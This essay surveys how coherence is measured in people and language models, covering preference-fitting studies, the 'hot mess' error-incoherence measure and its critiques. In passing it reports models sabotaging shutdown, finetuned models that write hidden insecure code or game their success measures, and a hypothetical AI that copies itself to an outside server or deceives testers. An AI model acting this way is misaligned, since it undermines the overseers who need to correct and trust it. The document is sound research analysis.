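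- a bet on the more likely of two outcomes or a bet on the less likely one, with the same prizes
- a risky bet or a sure $15
- matching pennies against earlier players, when the subject knew how many of them had chosen each side
- two games against other people in the room, one of them matching pennies

The third task is equivalent to the first, though it looks different. If 80 per cent of the earlier players chose left, the subject should give the best reply to left all 20 times. The earlier players have already moved, so the subject gains nothing by being unpredictable. Even so, 44 per cent of subjects mixed in this case, and 76 per cent did so when the split was 55 to 45.

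Agranov and colleagues found that people who mixed in one kind of choice tended to mix in the others. Of their subjects, 52 per cent mixed in all four kinds and 17 per cent in none. Subjects also mixed somewhat more in games than in equivalent private bets. Someone who varies their moves in matching pennies may therefore be trying to stay unpredictable, or may just vary their choices whenever a question is repeated.

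In a further experiment, the researchers tried to separate mistakes from preferences. New subjects made their 20 choices one at a time, and learned after each whether it was the one that counted. Of these subjects, 41 per cent mixed in the inferior bet, compared with 64 per cent in the original experiment. The figure stayed low, at 45 per cent, when the same subjects went back to making all 20 choices on one screen. Choosing one at a time with feedback made no clear difference to choices between a risky bet and a sure sum. For some people, mixing in an inferior bet seems to be a mistake they can learn to avoid, whereas mixing between a risky bet and a sure sum looks more like a real preference.

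In the original experiment, subjects who made the mistake of mixing in the inferior bets had expected earnings of $17.14 on those questions, compared with $18.35 for those who did not. Mixing between the risky bet and the sure sum made no significant difference to earnings.

None of the theories that Agranov and colleagues considered explained all the results. Cerreia-Vioglio's theory cannot account for mixing in inferior bets. A mistaken belief that a losing number is "due" cannot account for the subjects who mixed just as much when a single draw settled all 20 bets. People were not merely trying to please the experimenters, either. In an online version, the instructions asked subjects, in red, to do the researchers a favour by choosing the same bet every time, and this request had no measurable effect.

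### Fitting utilities to language models

Researchers have used similar methods to test whether language models have stable values. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. Each model answered "A" or "B" to indicate which outcome it preferred. The researchers repeated each question with the options in both orders, counted how often each option was chosen, and fitted Thurstone's model to the results.

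The larger models looked very consistent. The chance of a cycle among three outcomes fell below 1 per cent in the largest models, whereas answering by coin toss would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. The fitted utilities also predicted the larger models' choices more accurately than the smaller models'. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of choices not used in the fitting.

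The method allows for some variation but also hides some. A model that always answers "A" will choose each outcome half the time once the researchers combine the two orders, so it will look indifferent even though it is responding to the position of the options.

Forcing a choice can also create an apparent preference. Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked the same model to compare lives in 11 countries on a rating scale. The model favoured some countries over others when the scale had four points and no middle, but chose neutral in every comparison when the scale had a fifth, neutral point.

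The obvious interpretation is that GPT-4o was indifferent and had to break ties somehow. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues suggest in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) that weak cues, such as associations with the countries' names, might break such ties. Stable cues could even make the answers perfectly transitive. But the neutral answers don't prove indifference either, because developers train models to give acceptable answers to sensitive questions. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model may deny a bias that its other choices reveal. Khan and colleagues ran this test on only one model.

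A harder test is to change the options and see whether the preference changes in the right direction. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (*Incoherent Values?*, 2026) took 100 statements, mostly like those in the earlier study, and wrote weaker and stronger versions of each to form a seven-step "ladder" from least to most desirable. They compared every step with 30 other statements, 20 times each. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved A to B, so its rate of choosing the ladder statement should never fall from one step to the next one up.

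On average, only 59.5 per cent of the ladder comparisons passed. The best result was 80.1 per cent, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. Larger models did not always score higher. Without reasoning, the smallest of three GPT-5.4 models scored 25.3 per cent, the middle one 54.1 per cent and the largest 41.3 per cent. All three scored higher with reasoning, and the smallest reached 58.2 per cent.

This result is compatible with the earlier finding of fewer than one cycle in a hundred because the ladder test is stricter. Suppose a model chooses a statement over its rival in 19 of 20 trials, and an improved version of the statement over the same rival in 18 of 20. The model fails the ladder test, even though it strongly prefers both versions to the rival and its majority choices contain no cycle. Such a result violates strong stochastic transitivity but not the weak version. Over whole ladders,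 the models' choices usually moved in the right direction.

Ajayi and colleagues argue that noise cannot explain the failures, because noise would affect all subjects equally, and the models did much worse on religion and personal freedom than on the survival of species. That argument is not convincing by itself, because in Thurstone's model noise causes the most reversals where the steps are closest in value, so some subjects should be worse than others. Their stronger evidence is that the models picked the better step about 97 per cent of the time when comparing the steps of a ladder directly. The researchers also used a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's answers, and individual comparisons were usually decisive. The failures therefore probably come more from shifts in a model's judgement depending on the pair being compared than from random variation in its answers.

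## Coherence as low variance across repeated attempts

Preference tests compare choices between different options. A newer approach is to give one system the same task many times and measure how much the results vary. It grew out of a small survey that the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein ran in 2023. He suspected that the more intelligent something is, the less its behaviour fits any one goal, an idea he called the "hot mess theory". Many warnings about advanced AI assume instead that a very intelligent machine would pursue a single goal relentlessly.

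### The 2023 survey

Volunteers listed 60 AI models, living things, well-known people and institutions. Five people ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Sohl-Dickstein did not tell them his hypothesis. Within each category, entries that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

The people who ranked intelligence largely agreed, but the coherence rankings differed widely, so the raters may have understood the question differently. The instructions described coherence in three ways: how well the behaviour could be explained as "trying to optimize a single fixed utility function", how well it fitted a consistent set of goals, and how far it avoided undermining itself. In the online discussion of *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026), a critique of Sohl-Dickstein's later work, one commenter argued that the first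 two descriptions suggest something that wants one specific, well-defined thing. By that standard a thermostat is more coherent than Google, but only because Google pursues many more aims, so if the raters mostly thought of the first two descriptions, they were ranking simplicity. The third description is different because a company can have a hundred aims that don't interfere with one another.

The way the volunteers made the lists could also have produced part of the pattern. Suppose an institution can become well known either by being very capable or by being very single-minded. A list of well-known institutions will then leave out most of those that are neither, and the two qualities will seem to conflict even if they are unrelated among all institutions.

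Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and hoped that objective measurements would replace the opinions. He also suggested restating his theory in terms of bias and variance.

### Bias and variance

Suppose we weigh a 100-gram weight many times on each of three kitchen scales. A scale's error is the average squared difference between its readings and 100.

| Readings | Squared bias | Variance | Error | Variance as a share of error |
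|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 105 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| 101 or 107, equally often | 16 | 9 | 25 | 0.36 |
| 95 or 105, equally often | 0 | 25 | 25 | 1 |

The second scale's readings average 104, which is 4 grams too high, so its squared bias is 16. Each reading is 3 grams from that average, so its variance is 9. Squared bias and variance always add up to the error:

error = bias² + variance

All three scales are equally inaccurate, but their errors differ. Subtracting 5 from every reading would correct the first scale, and averaging many readings would correct the third.

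*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote after joining the AI company Anthropic, applies this idea to language models. It defines *error-incoherence*, shown in the last column of the table, as variance divided by error. A model scores 0 if it makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its answers scatter around the right answer with no consistent bias.

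The measure needs a target, because someone who did not know the true weight could calculate the variance of the readings but not their bias. The full formula has a third term, *irreducible noise*, for randomness or mistakes in the target. Hägele and colleagues set this to zero, which assumes that every answer key is correct. If a key is wrong, a model that always gives the right answer will seem consistently biased.

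Machine-learning researchers normally measure bias and variance by training a model several times, with different data or random settings, and comparing the resulting models. Hägele and colleagues instead keep one trained model and vary only the random draws it makes while answering and, in some tests, the worked examples in its prompt.

### Multiple-choice answers and computer code

Multiple-choice answers have no distance in grams, so Hägele and colleagues mainly use a logarithmic version. In each attempt, the model gives every option a probability. The error of an attempt is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct option, which is zero for complete confidence in the right answer and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The calculation then has three steps:

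1. Average the errors of all the attempts.
2. Find a central distribution by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities given to each option, then rescaling so that they add up to one. The error of this central distribution is the squared bias.
3. Measure how far each attempt is from the central distribution, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The average is the variance.

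For example, suppose there are two options, A and B, and A is correct. A model gives A a probability of 80 per cent in one attempt and 20 per cent in another. With natural logarithms, the errors are 0.22 and 1.61, which average 0.92. The geometric mean is 0.4 for both options, so the central distribution is 50:50 and the squared bias is 0.69. The variance is the remaining 0.22, and error-incoherence is 0.24. A model that gave A a 40 per cent chance both times would have the same total error, but all of it would be bias.

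For a set of questions, Hägele and colleagues divide the total variance by the total error, so questions with large errors count for more than they would in an average of the separate ratios. The researchers took at least 30 samples per question. On two question sets, these were three attempts with each of ten selections of worked examples. A check with 100 samples showed that the overall figures stabilise at around 30 samples, although the figures for individual questions may not.

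Computer code is simpler to score, because it either passes or fails each automatic test. If a model's code passes a test in a fraction q of attempts, the error is 1 − q, the squared bias is (1 − q)² and the variance is q(1 − q). Dividing the variance by the error gives q, so error-incoherence for a single test equals the pass rate. It is 0.9 for a test that the model passes nine times in ten and 0.1 for one that it passes once in ten.

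### What the experiments found

Hägele and colleagues did most of the research in the summer of 2025, with what were then leading models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. To study the effect of size, they used three families of models that anyone can download, mainly Qwen3, which comes in sizes up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The tasks were:

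- GPQA and MMLU, which are multiple-choice tests of scientific reasoning and general knowledge;
- SWE-bench, in which models fix problems in real software;
- questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its goals;
- an artificial task in which small models learned to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function.

Hägele and colleagues' most consistent result was that error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models wrote, on average, a longer chain of thought before answering. In the software task, it rose with the number of actions the models took.

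Models reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain this. To check, the researchers split the attempts at each question into those longer and shorter than the median. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but had much higher error-incoherence. This comparison controls for differences between questions, but it does not prove that long reasoning causes error-incoherence, because a model may reason longer when it has already become confused.

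The results for size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate in every group of MMLU questions. Their error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues describe the trend on the hardest questions as noisy. Results on GPQA were similar. Of the two other families, error-incoherence on the hardest MMLU questions also rose with size in Gemma 3, but not in Llama 3.

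In the artificial task, error-incoherence clearly rose with model size. Larger models reduced bias much faster than variance, which Hägele and colleagues took as a sign that models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably. The models were tiny, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, and always chose the most likely next symbol, so they would have repeated themselves exactly from the same starting point. The variance therefore came from the 4,096 different starting points and is rather different from the scatter of repeated answers to one question.

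Raising the models' reasoning settings lowered error-incoherence slightly on GPQA for every model tested except Sonnet 4, but this effect was much smaller than the difference between naturally long and short attempts. Averaging several answers, known as *ensembling*, reduced it more. With 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same, as the theory predicts. Hägele and colleagues note that ensembling is impractical for many real-world actions, because an agent usually can't go back and try again.

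Some safety questions had no fixed answers, so the researchers could not calculate bias. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured only how much those numbers varied. Longer reasoning generally went with more variation here too.

### From test errors to the behaviour of future AI

Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In their blog post, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown.

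They qualify this conclusion. They did not investigate why error-incoherence rises with the length of reasoning, and can only suggest reasons, such as that small deviations tend to accumulate over many steps unless something corrects them. They also could not study hidden or open-ended goals, which have no agreed target.

Their most important qualification concerns badly chosen training goals. They divide bias into two parts: the gap between what a model does and what its developers trained it to do, and the gap between that training goal and what the developers wanted. They believe the second gap was negligible in their tasks. Where it is large, they expect it to dominate, since more capable models would pursue the wrong goal more accurately. The results therefore offer little reassurance about an AI trained toward the wrong goal.

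### The criticisms of February 2026

In the critique mentioned above, which appeared soon after the research, a writer who uses the name RobertM pointed out that a broken model that gives the same answer to everything counts as extremely coherent. Conversely, a model with a variance of one thousandth and a bias of one millionth would have an error-incoherence of almost 1, although it would hardly ever be wrong. RobertM saw no reason to think that such a model would not coherently pursue goals contrary to human interests.

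RobertM's broader complaint was that the original paper called its measure simply "incoherence". Readers would take this to mean confused or self-defeating behaviour, and RobertM argued that the paper relied on that meaning to draw its conclusions. A commenter compared this to an old failing in AI research, in which researchers name a new quantity after a familiar human trait, experiment on the quantity, and then announce discoveries about the trait.

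In a reply below the critique, one of the paper's authors largely accepted the point about the word and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The author listed two other kinds of coherence that the research had not studied: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single attempt fit together. The author also agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for AI safety.

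The revised paper and blog post call the measure "error-incoherence" or "error incoherence". The blog post's original heading "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" became "Scale doesn't imply errors will be more coherent", which is closer to what the experiments measured. But the paper's new abstract still predicts that failures on harder tasks will come with "more incoherent behavior", which again sounds like a claim about behaviour in general.

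The authors kept their position on other points. They accepted that a model that always gives the same answer has no error-incoherence, but argued that this follows from the definition, because the measure concerns the kind of error and not the amount. They also thought that high variance with low bias would be good news, because if such a model did pursue an unwanted goal, different copies would at least be less likely to pursue the same one.

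A commenter gave a fuller argument for the paper's relevance. Some researchers fear that AI systems will become good at achieving goals in general before they reliably have the right ones. Such a system would be able to find the best way to reach its wrong goal, so it should usually fail in the same way each time. If capable models' errors mostly vary at random between attempts, that counts against this fear, but the commenter called the evidence extremely weak.

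RobertM was not persuaded, partly because a deceptive system might behave well throughout testing, and its few errors there could be random slips. One of the authors replied that deception is a form of bias, since a deceptive system consistently brings about an outcome people do not want. That is true of its behaviour as a whole, but researchers can calculate bias only on the tasks they set, so they would miss the bias of a system that waits until the tests are over.

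RobertM also accused the paper of selective emphasis in its claims about model size, but after criticism withdrew a statement that coherence had increased with size in "almost every experiment". *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* argued that the experiments leave the paper's conclusion underdetermined, even apart from the problems with the word. Another commenter noted that optimal players of many games choose at random, so the definition would make them look heavily incoherent.

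### Other reasons why answers vary

Later in 2026, Graham and colleagues argued that research on coherence has paid too little attention to two harmless reasons for inconsistent answers.

Ambiguous instructions can make a model's behaviour vary across repeated attempts. In one experiment, researchers told models to work through a series of problems and also to allow themselves to be shut down. The models often sabotaged the shutdown, which looked like an attempt at self-preservation. Other researchers later found that most of this resistance disappeared when the instructions made clear that the shutdown took priority over the problems. The models may simply have read the original instructions differently on different attempts.

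A model's answers can also vary because it has no preference between two options but must name one. Variation alone can't show whether the model was confused, interpreted the question differently across attempts, or was indifferent.

Graham and colleagues therefore wrote 175 questions for which neither excuse is plausible. The questions are short and clear, and either the stakes are high or one answer is plainly better. One is whether it is fine to drive home after four beers in two hours. Others concern everyday ethics, the safety of AI, the model's own abilities and motives, and users with mistaken beliefs. The model can answer in its own words. If it says a question is unclear every time, or refuses to answer every time, that counts as a consistent position.

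They put each question to a model 20 times. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then read all 20 answers together and sorted them into incompatible positions. Two answers are incompatible if no single agent could sincerely endorse both, so differences in wording alone do not count.

The score for a question is the *entropy* of this grouping, which measures how evenly the answers are spread over the positions. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the fractions of answers in each group, the entropy is

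H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …).

Raising the number e to the power H gives an effective number of positions.

| How the 20 answers divide | Entropy | Effective number of positions |
|---|---|---|
| All compatible | 0 | 1 |
| 19 against 1 | 0.20 | 1.22 |
| 10 against 10 | 0.69 | 2 |
| All incompatible with each other | 3.00 | 20 |

This measure requires no answer key, but it cannot detect an answer that is consistently wrong, so the objection about constant answers applies here too. Graham and colleagues claim only that a high score is a sign of serious trouble; a low score does not guarantee that a model is coherent.

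### Ordinary models and narrowly trained ones

Graham and colleagues tested 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, ranging from small ones to Claude Fable 5. The average entropy was 0.06, about what a model would score if one of its 20 answers dissented on three questions out of ten and all 20 agreed on the rest. All 20 answers were compatible on 71 to 94 per cent of the questions, depending on the model.

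They compared these models with *narrow finetunes*, models trained further on one narrow kind of example. Safety researchers use some of these as "model organisms", deliberately misaligned models to study in place of a dangerous AI. All the finetunes started from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. One had learned to write insecure code without mentioning the flaws, and another to satisfy a stated measure of success without doing the work.

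These models contradicted themselves far more often. The insecure-code model's average entropy was 0.89, equivalent to roughly 2.4 positions per question. Asked 20 times who it was, GPT-4.1 gave the same account of itself every time, while the insecure-code version gave five incompatible ones. A third finetune, trained on harmless-looking facts that together match Adolf Hitler's biography, was as likely to mention Hitler when a user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who the model was. This suggests a general tendency to bring up Hitler more than a stable identity, although other researchers had described the model as adopting a Hitler persona.

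Graham and colleagues tried several remedies. Adding written-out reasoning to the training examples reduced entropy by 0.16 to 0.33 in three models, but they remained much less consistent than ordinary models. A more conversational tone made no clear difference. In the two models trained on politically slanted answers about economics, mixing in an equal number of ordinary examples restored normal consistency. The researchers acknowledge that the number of trials was small.

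Damage to the models' general ability could explain some of the contradictions, but not all of them. The two most inconsistent models, the insecure-code model and the model that gamed its measures, scored 78 and 74 per cent on a test of school mathematics, compared with 94 per cent for GPT-4.1. But most of the other finetunes lost no measurable ability, and several of them still contradicted themselves often.

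In a smaller experiment, Graham and colleagues tested whether a question's framing mattered by asking each of 20 mostly factual questions in three ways, for example neutrally, with the offer of a tip and with a threat. Ordinary models kept to one position across all 60 answers on at least 17 of the questions. The two most inconsistent finetunes did so on none, and most of their variation occurred between answers to the same version, so they were not just reacting to tips and threats.

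The sorting of answers seems reliable. When the judging model sorted the same answers again in a different order, its two results matched 92 per cent of the time on whether the answers contained more than one position. A much smaller judging model agreed with it equally often. The choice of questions is harder to check. Graham and colleagues decided for themselves what was clear and important, and they admit that their idea of a clear-cut answer is close to what companies train their models to say. This could favour the ordinary models, but it is less likely to explain why a model gives inconsistent answers about who it is.

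### Measuring the "hot mess" again

Graham and colleagues also re-examined the earlier data on model size. Each attempt in that data produced a single letter, so the model in effect gave one option a probability of 1 and the others 0. Because the logarithm of zero is infinite, Hägele and colleagues replaced the zeros with 10⁻¹², which gives a wrong letter an error of about 27.6.

Let g be the fraction of attempts that give the correct answer, and m the fraction that give the model's most common answer, right or wrong. Graham and colleagues show that, approximately:

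- error = 27.6 × (1 − g)
- squared bias = 27.6 × (m − g)
- variance = 27.6 × (1 − m)

These formulas hold because the geometric mean turns even a modest lead into near certainty. If eight answers out of nine are A and one is B, the central distribution favours A by a factor of about two billion. When the most common answer is correct, the central distribution has almost no error of its own, so the bias disappears and all the error counts as variance.

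Graham and colleagues confirmed this by running invented sets of nine answers through the original researchers' code. The last column shows how often an answer differs from the most common one.

| Correct answers | Wrong answer B | Wrong answer C | Error-incoherence | Answers that differ from the most common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 11% |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 | 11% |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.997 | 56% |
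| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.940 | 67% |

The first two models are equally consistent, but the first, which is usually right, has eight times the error-incoherence of the second, which is usually wrong. The second model departs from its usual answer one time in nine and is wrong eight times in nine, so its ratio is 1/8. The first model even scores higher than the last, which divides its answers equally among all three options.

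The effect also occurs without logarithms. Hägele and colleagues used another version of error-incoherence, based on squared distances between probabilities. If a model answers with single letters and only ever gives the correct answer or one particular wrong answer to a question, its error-incoherence in that version equals the fraction of attempts that are correct, as it does for a software test.

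For a set of questions, the logarithmic measure is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual answer divided by the number that are wrong. This ratio can change with model size. Suppose two models each answer ten questions ten times. The smaller model gives the same wrong answer every time on four questions and is right seven times in ten on the other six. The larger model is right nine times in ten on every question. The ratio is then 18/58, or about 0.31, for the smaller model and 10/10, or 1, for the larger.

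| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 42% | 90% |
| Answers that differ from the model's usual one | 18% | 10% |
| Error-incoherence | 0.31 | 1.00 |

The larger model is more accurate and more consistent, but its error-incoherence is more than three times as high. The smaller model's 40 identical wrong answers increase its total error without adding variance, which lowers its ratio of variance to total error.

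Graham and colleagues applied four other measures to the original answers from Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3:

- the entropy of the answers
- how often two answers to the same question disagree
- how often an answer differs from the most common one
- how often a model gets a question wrong that it usually gets right

On the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, all four measures were lower for the largest model in each family than for the smallest, and the same was true on GPQA. The first three do not use the answer key. They measure the amount of scatter rather than its share of the error, so a model does not score worse merely because it has stopped making consistent mistakes.

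Error-incoherence still describes the errors that remain, which is what Hägele and colleagues wanted to study. They said explicitly that a model could improve overall while its error-incoherence rose. If a model is right eight times out of nine, its one failure is unusual and asking again will probably fix it, as a high ratio correctly indicates. But a high ratio does not imply that larger models behave more erratically, and the re-measurement suggests that they behaved less erratically in these tests.

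Failures can also serve a purpose when the ratio is high. Suppose an AI does its job properly 19 times in 20 and otherwise copies itself to an outside server, always for the same reason. If researchers score the copying as wrong and the other 19 attempts as right, error-incoherence is 1, the same as for an AI that does something different and pointless each time it fails. The measure detects whether a failure is typical of the model, but a rare failure can still be part of a plan.

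The finding about the length of reasoning holds up better. Models made more errors on the questions where they reasoned longest, which would have lowered the ratio if the scatter had stayed the same. The ratio went up, so the scatter must have grown faster than the errors.

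## Whether optimal mixing counts as incoherence

A good rock-paper-scissors player chooses each move with a probability of one third, and so keeps giving different answers to the same question. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objected to error-incoherence on this basis. The commenter feared that researchers would end up defining the behaviour of very capable AI systems in many valuable and dangerous settings as noise.

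### Scoring players of rock-paper-scissors

Error-incoherence needs a correct answer, and rock-paper-scissors has none, because the best move depends on the opponent's. Suppose a tester marks paper as correct anyway. For the squared-error form, write each move as three numbers, with a 1 for the chosen move and a 0 for each of the others. The calculation for an even mixer is then:

- Paper has no error, while rock and scissors are each at a squared distance of 2 from the target. The average error is 4/3.
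- The average answer is one third for each move. Its squared distance from the target is 4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9 = 2/3, which is the squared bias.
- The remaining 2/3 is variance, so error-incoherence is 0.5.

The logarithmic form gives 0.94, the figure Graham and colleagues obtained for nine answers split equally among three options. The rest of the table is an illustrative calculation, not a published result. It counts a win as 1 and a loss as −1.

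| Player | Exploitability | Paper "correct": logarithmic | Paper "correct": squared | Rock "correct": logarithmic | Rock "correct": squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draws each move a third of the time | 0 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Rotates rock, paper, scissors | 1 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Draws paper two thirds of the time, rock one third | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Always plays rock | 1 | 0 | 0 | Undefined | Undefined |

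If paper is the target, the player who always shows rock gets the best possible score, although an observant opponent would win every round. If rock is the target, this player makes no errors, so the ratio is zero divided by zero. The player who rotates scores the same as the player who mixes evenly because the measure doesn't depend on the order of the moves, but anyone who spots the rotation can win every time.

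Real draws would rarely divide so evenly. If 30 draws gave 11 rocks, 10 papers and 9 scissors, the logarithmic score would be 0.97, 0.93 or 0.88, depending on whether the tester had marked rock, paper or scissors as correct.

### The argument against variance measures

The commenter's objection amounts to an argument in four steps:

1. If one stable goal fully explains an agent's behaviour, the agent is coherent.
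2. The goal of winning fully explains why a player mixes at equilibrium odds.
3. Measures based on variance score this mixing as incoherent.
4. So these measures do not measure coherence.

The first step is too easy to satisfy if an observer can invent the goal after seeing the behaviour. The observer can credit any player with the goal of doing exactly what they did, and then even a random twitch serves a stable goal perfectly. The goal is informative only if it also predicts what the player would do in other circumstances.

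The goal of winning does predict this. Suppose a win with rock counts double for both players. In equilibrium, each player shows paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. Paper becomes more likely, even though the extra reward is for rock, because paper beats rock. Someone who understands the game and wants to win will shift towards these odds, while someone who picks evenly out of habit will not.

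The step also depends on what "coherent" means. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes a goal-directed system as one that consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. A player who mixes evenly against an observant opponent fits this description, because they consistently pursue the favoured outcome even though their actions vary.

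Nau and McCardle (1990) define coherence by exposure to *arbitrage*, meaning trades that earn somebody else a sure profit, rather than by variation. They treat shares in a player's prospects as if people could trade them, and their most basic standard requires each player to avoid strategies that expose them individually to arbitrage. Every move in rock-paper-scissors is the best reply to some move, so none exposes its player to a sure loss. A player who mixes evenly and one who always shows rock therefore both meet this standard.

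Commenters on the critique described another sense of incoherence, in which an agent's parts work against each other. One example was a person who keeps making and abandoning the same commitment, even though it has never lasted before. The even mixer is not incoherent in this sense, because showing rock in one round does not undo the benefit of having shown paper in another, and the possibility of each move makes it harder for an opponent to exploit the others.

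The second step is true of strategies but not of individual moves, which are what variance measures use. A player who wants to win has a reason to choose equal odds against an opponent who might learn the odds, but only the random draw explains why the player showed rock in the seventh round.

### Indifference between moves and between strategies

Graham and colleagues treat indifference as a harmless reason for varied answers. If optimal mixing were simply a case of indifference, their exception would already cover it.

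When the opponent mixes evenly, a player trying to win can mix evenly too but does not have to. The philosopher Gibbard (1992) agreed that there is something strange about such equilibria and said that he could not resolve it.

But a player can be indifferent between moves and still care a lot about the strategy. Suppose each win is worth a dollar, each loss costs a dollar, and the player gets an extra 10 cents for every rock. A player who believes the opponent will keep mixing evenly should play rock every time, but one whose opponent knows the player's odds and responds to them should ignore the bonus. Moving one percentage point from paper to rock would earn an extra 0.1 cents a round in bonuses but lose 1 cent a round to an opponent who responded. Against such an opponent, the player should keep to equal odds unless the bonus is more than a dollar.

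Indifference therefore explains why the player does not mind which move comes up, but not why the player wants a random draw. A clearer case is the leader from an earlier section who commits to a mixture and strictly prefers it to either action.

### What happens when the target changes

Whether variance measures penalise optimal mixing depends on how the tester asks the question. In the main multiple-choice results of Hägele and colleagues, the leading commercial models state a probability for each option. A good rock-paper-scissors player would state one third for each move every time. Its answers would not vary, so its error-incoherence would be zero, even though the same strategy scores 0.94 when the tester asks for single moves.

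The instructions in that format said each question had a single correct answer. For a game, a tester could instead use a distribution or a payoff as the target. The table shows the results in the squared-error form. In the last two rows, the opponent knows the player's strategy and plays the best response to it, and the target is the value of the game, which is zero.

| Target | What the tester scores | Even mixer: error | Even mixer: error-incoherence | Always rock: error | Always rock: error-incoherence |
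|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Single moves | 1.33 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Paper | Stated odds | 0.67 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| One third for each move | Single moves | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| One third for each move | Stated odds | 0 | Undefined | 0.67 | 0 |
| A payoff of zero | Result of each round | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A payoff of zero | Expected payoff | 0 | Undefined | 1 | 0 |

Making the target a distribution does not help if the tester still scores single moves. Every move is equally far from an even mixture, so both players have the same total error. The perfect mixer gets the worst possible score because all its error is variance. Scoring each round's result has a similar flaw, since it counts luck as variance.

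The perfect player makes no error when the tester compares odds with odds, or expected payoff with the value of the game. In those two rows, the total error separates the players correctly, but the ratio is undefined for the perfect player. This is a general limit of error-incoherence, which describes how an agent fails and so cannot describe an agent that makes no errors.

Sohl-Dickstein made much the same point in reply to criticism of the research. He said that the measure concerns how much variance contributes to error, and is separate from how self-consistent a model's successful attempts are. On that account, the measure is not meant to describe variation in a successful player's choices.

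Measures with no target count optimal mixing as incoherence. If a player mixes evenly among three options, two draws disagree two thirds of the time, and the entropy of the draws is about 1.10 nats. That is higher than the average of 0.89 for the insecure-code model, one of the most inconsistent models that Graham and colleagues tested.

### Whether different moves are incompatible

Graham and colleagues, however, count differences between answers as incoherence only when no single agent could sincerely endorse all of the answers. One of their examples is answers that recommend contradictory actions, and "play rock" and "play paper" might seem to qualify.

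Whether "play rock" and "play paper" contradict each other depends on what the speaker means. If each answer means that its move is the best one, they contradict each other, and both are false against an opponent who mixes evenly. If each only reports the move drawn at random that time, an agent can consistently give both answers because it endorses the rule that generated them. A model that can answer in its own words could also recommend an even mixture every time, which would count as a single position.

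The reasons a player gives for a move may reveal more about coherence than the move itself. A player might say in one round that rock is best because nobody expects it, and in the next that rock is hopeless because everybody expects it. The player could still be choosing each move with exactly the right frequency, but these statements about the game would contradict each other.

The same approach works for the question about driving home after four beers. An adviser who sometimes says yes and sometimes says no cannot defend the answers as draws from a sensible mixture, because one answer is dangerous and being unpredictable has no benefit. If the adviser read a full record of their own answers, they would have to retract some of them, whereas an even mixer would find nothing to correct in theirs.

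Graham and colleagues chose questions on which a model should not be indifferent, so a game like rock-paper-scissors would not belong in their set. Their measure would wrongly count a player who mixes evenly as incoherent only if a tester used it on a game and treated each move as a claim about which move is best.

### What the counterexample proves

A single counterexample is enough to show that variance and incoherence are different things. Variance may still be useful evidence of incoherence, just as a fast pulse can be a useful sign of illness even though running also causes one.

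Varied answers are stronger evidence of disorder when an orderly agent would rarely vary its answers on the same task. Suppose a disordered agent varies its answers on 80 per cent of questions of any kind, while an orderly agent does so on 2 per cent of quiz questions. If the two kinds of agent are equally common, varied answers to a quiz question are 40 times as likely to come from a disordered agent as from an orderly one. In rock-paper-scissors against an observant opponent, an orderly agent would vary its choices almost every time, so variation would be slight evidence of order.

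The argument supports only the narrower conclusion that, on tasks that reward mixing, high variance alone does not show that an agent is incoherent.

Hägele and colleagues can reply that they used only tasks with well-defined targets, not tasks of this kind. They also did not penalise every kind of variation. In the software task they scored which tests a model's code passed, so a model could write a different program each time and still have no variance if the same tests passed. In the artificial task they scored how close the model ended up to the lowest point, whatever route it took.

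This defence works better for the paper's measurements than for its forecasts, which cover how advanced AI will fail on complex tasks in general. Some of those tasks, such as bidding, negotiating and defending computer networks, involve opponents, and a high variance score on them could reflect confusion or good play. Even the commenter who expected consistent failures from a capable system with the wrong goal made an exception for situations where randomising is at least as good as any definite action.

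Optimal mixing in games cannot explain the results, though. When a model gives different answers to the same chemistry question, no opponent gains by predicting them. The correct answer is fixed before the model answers, so always choosing the option it thinks most likely would score at least as well on average.

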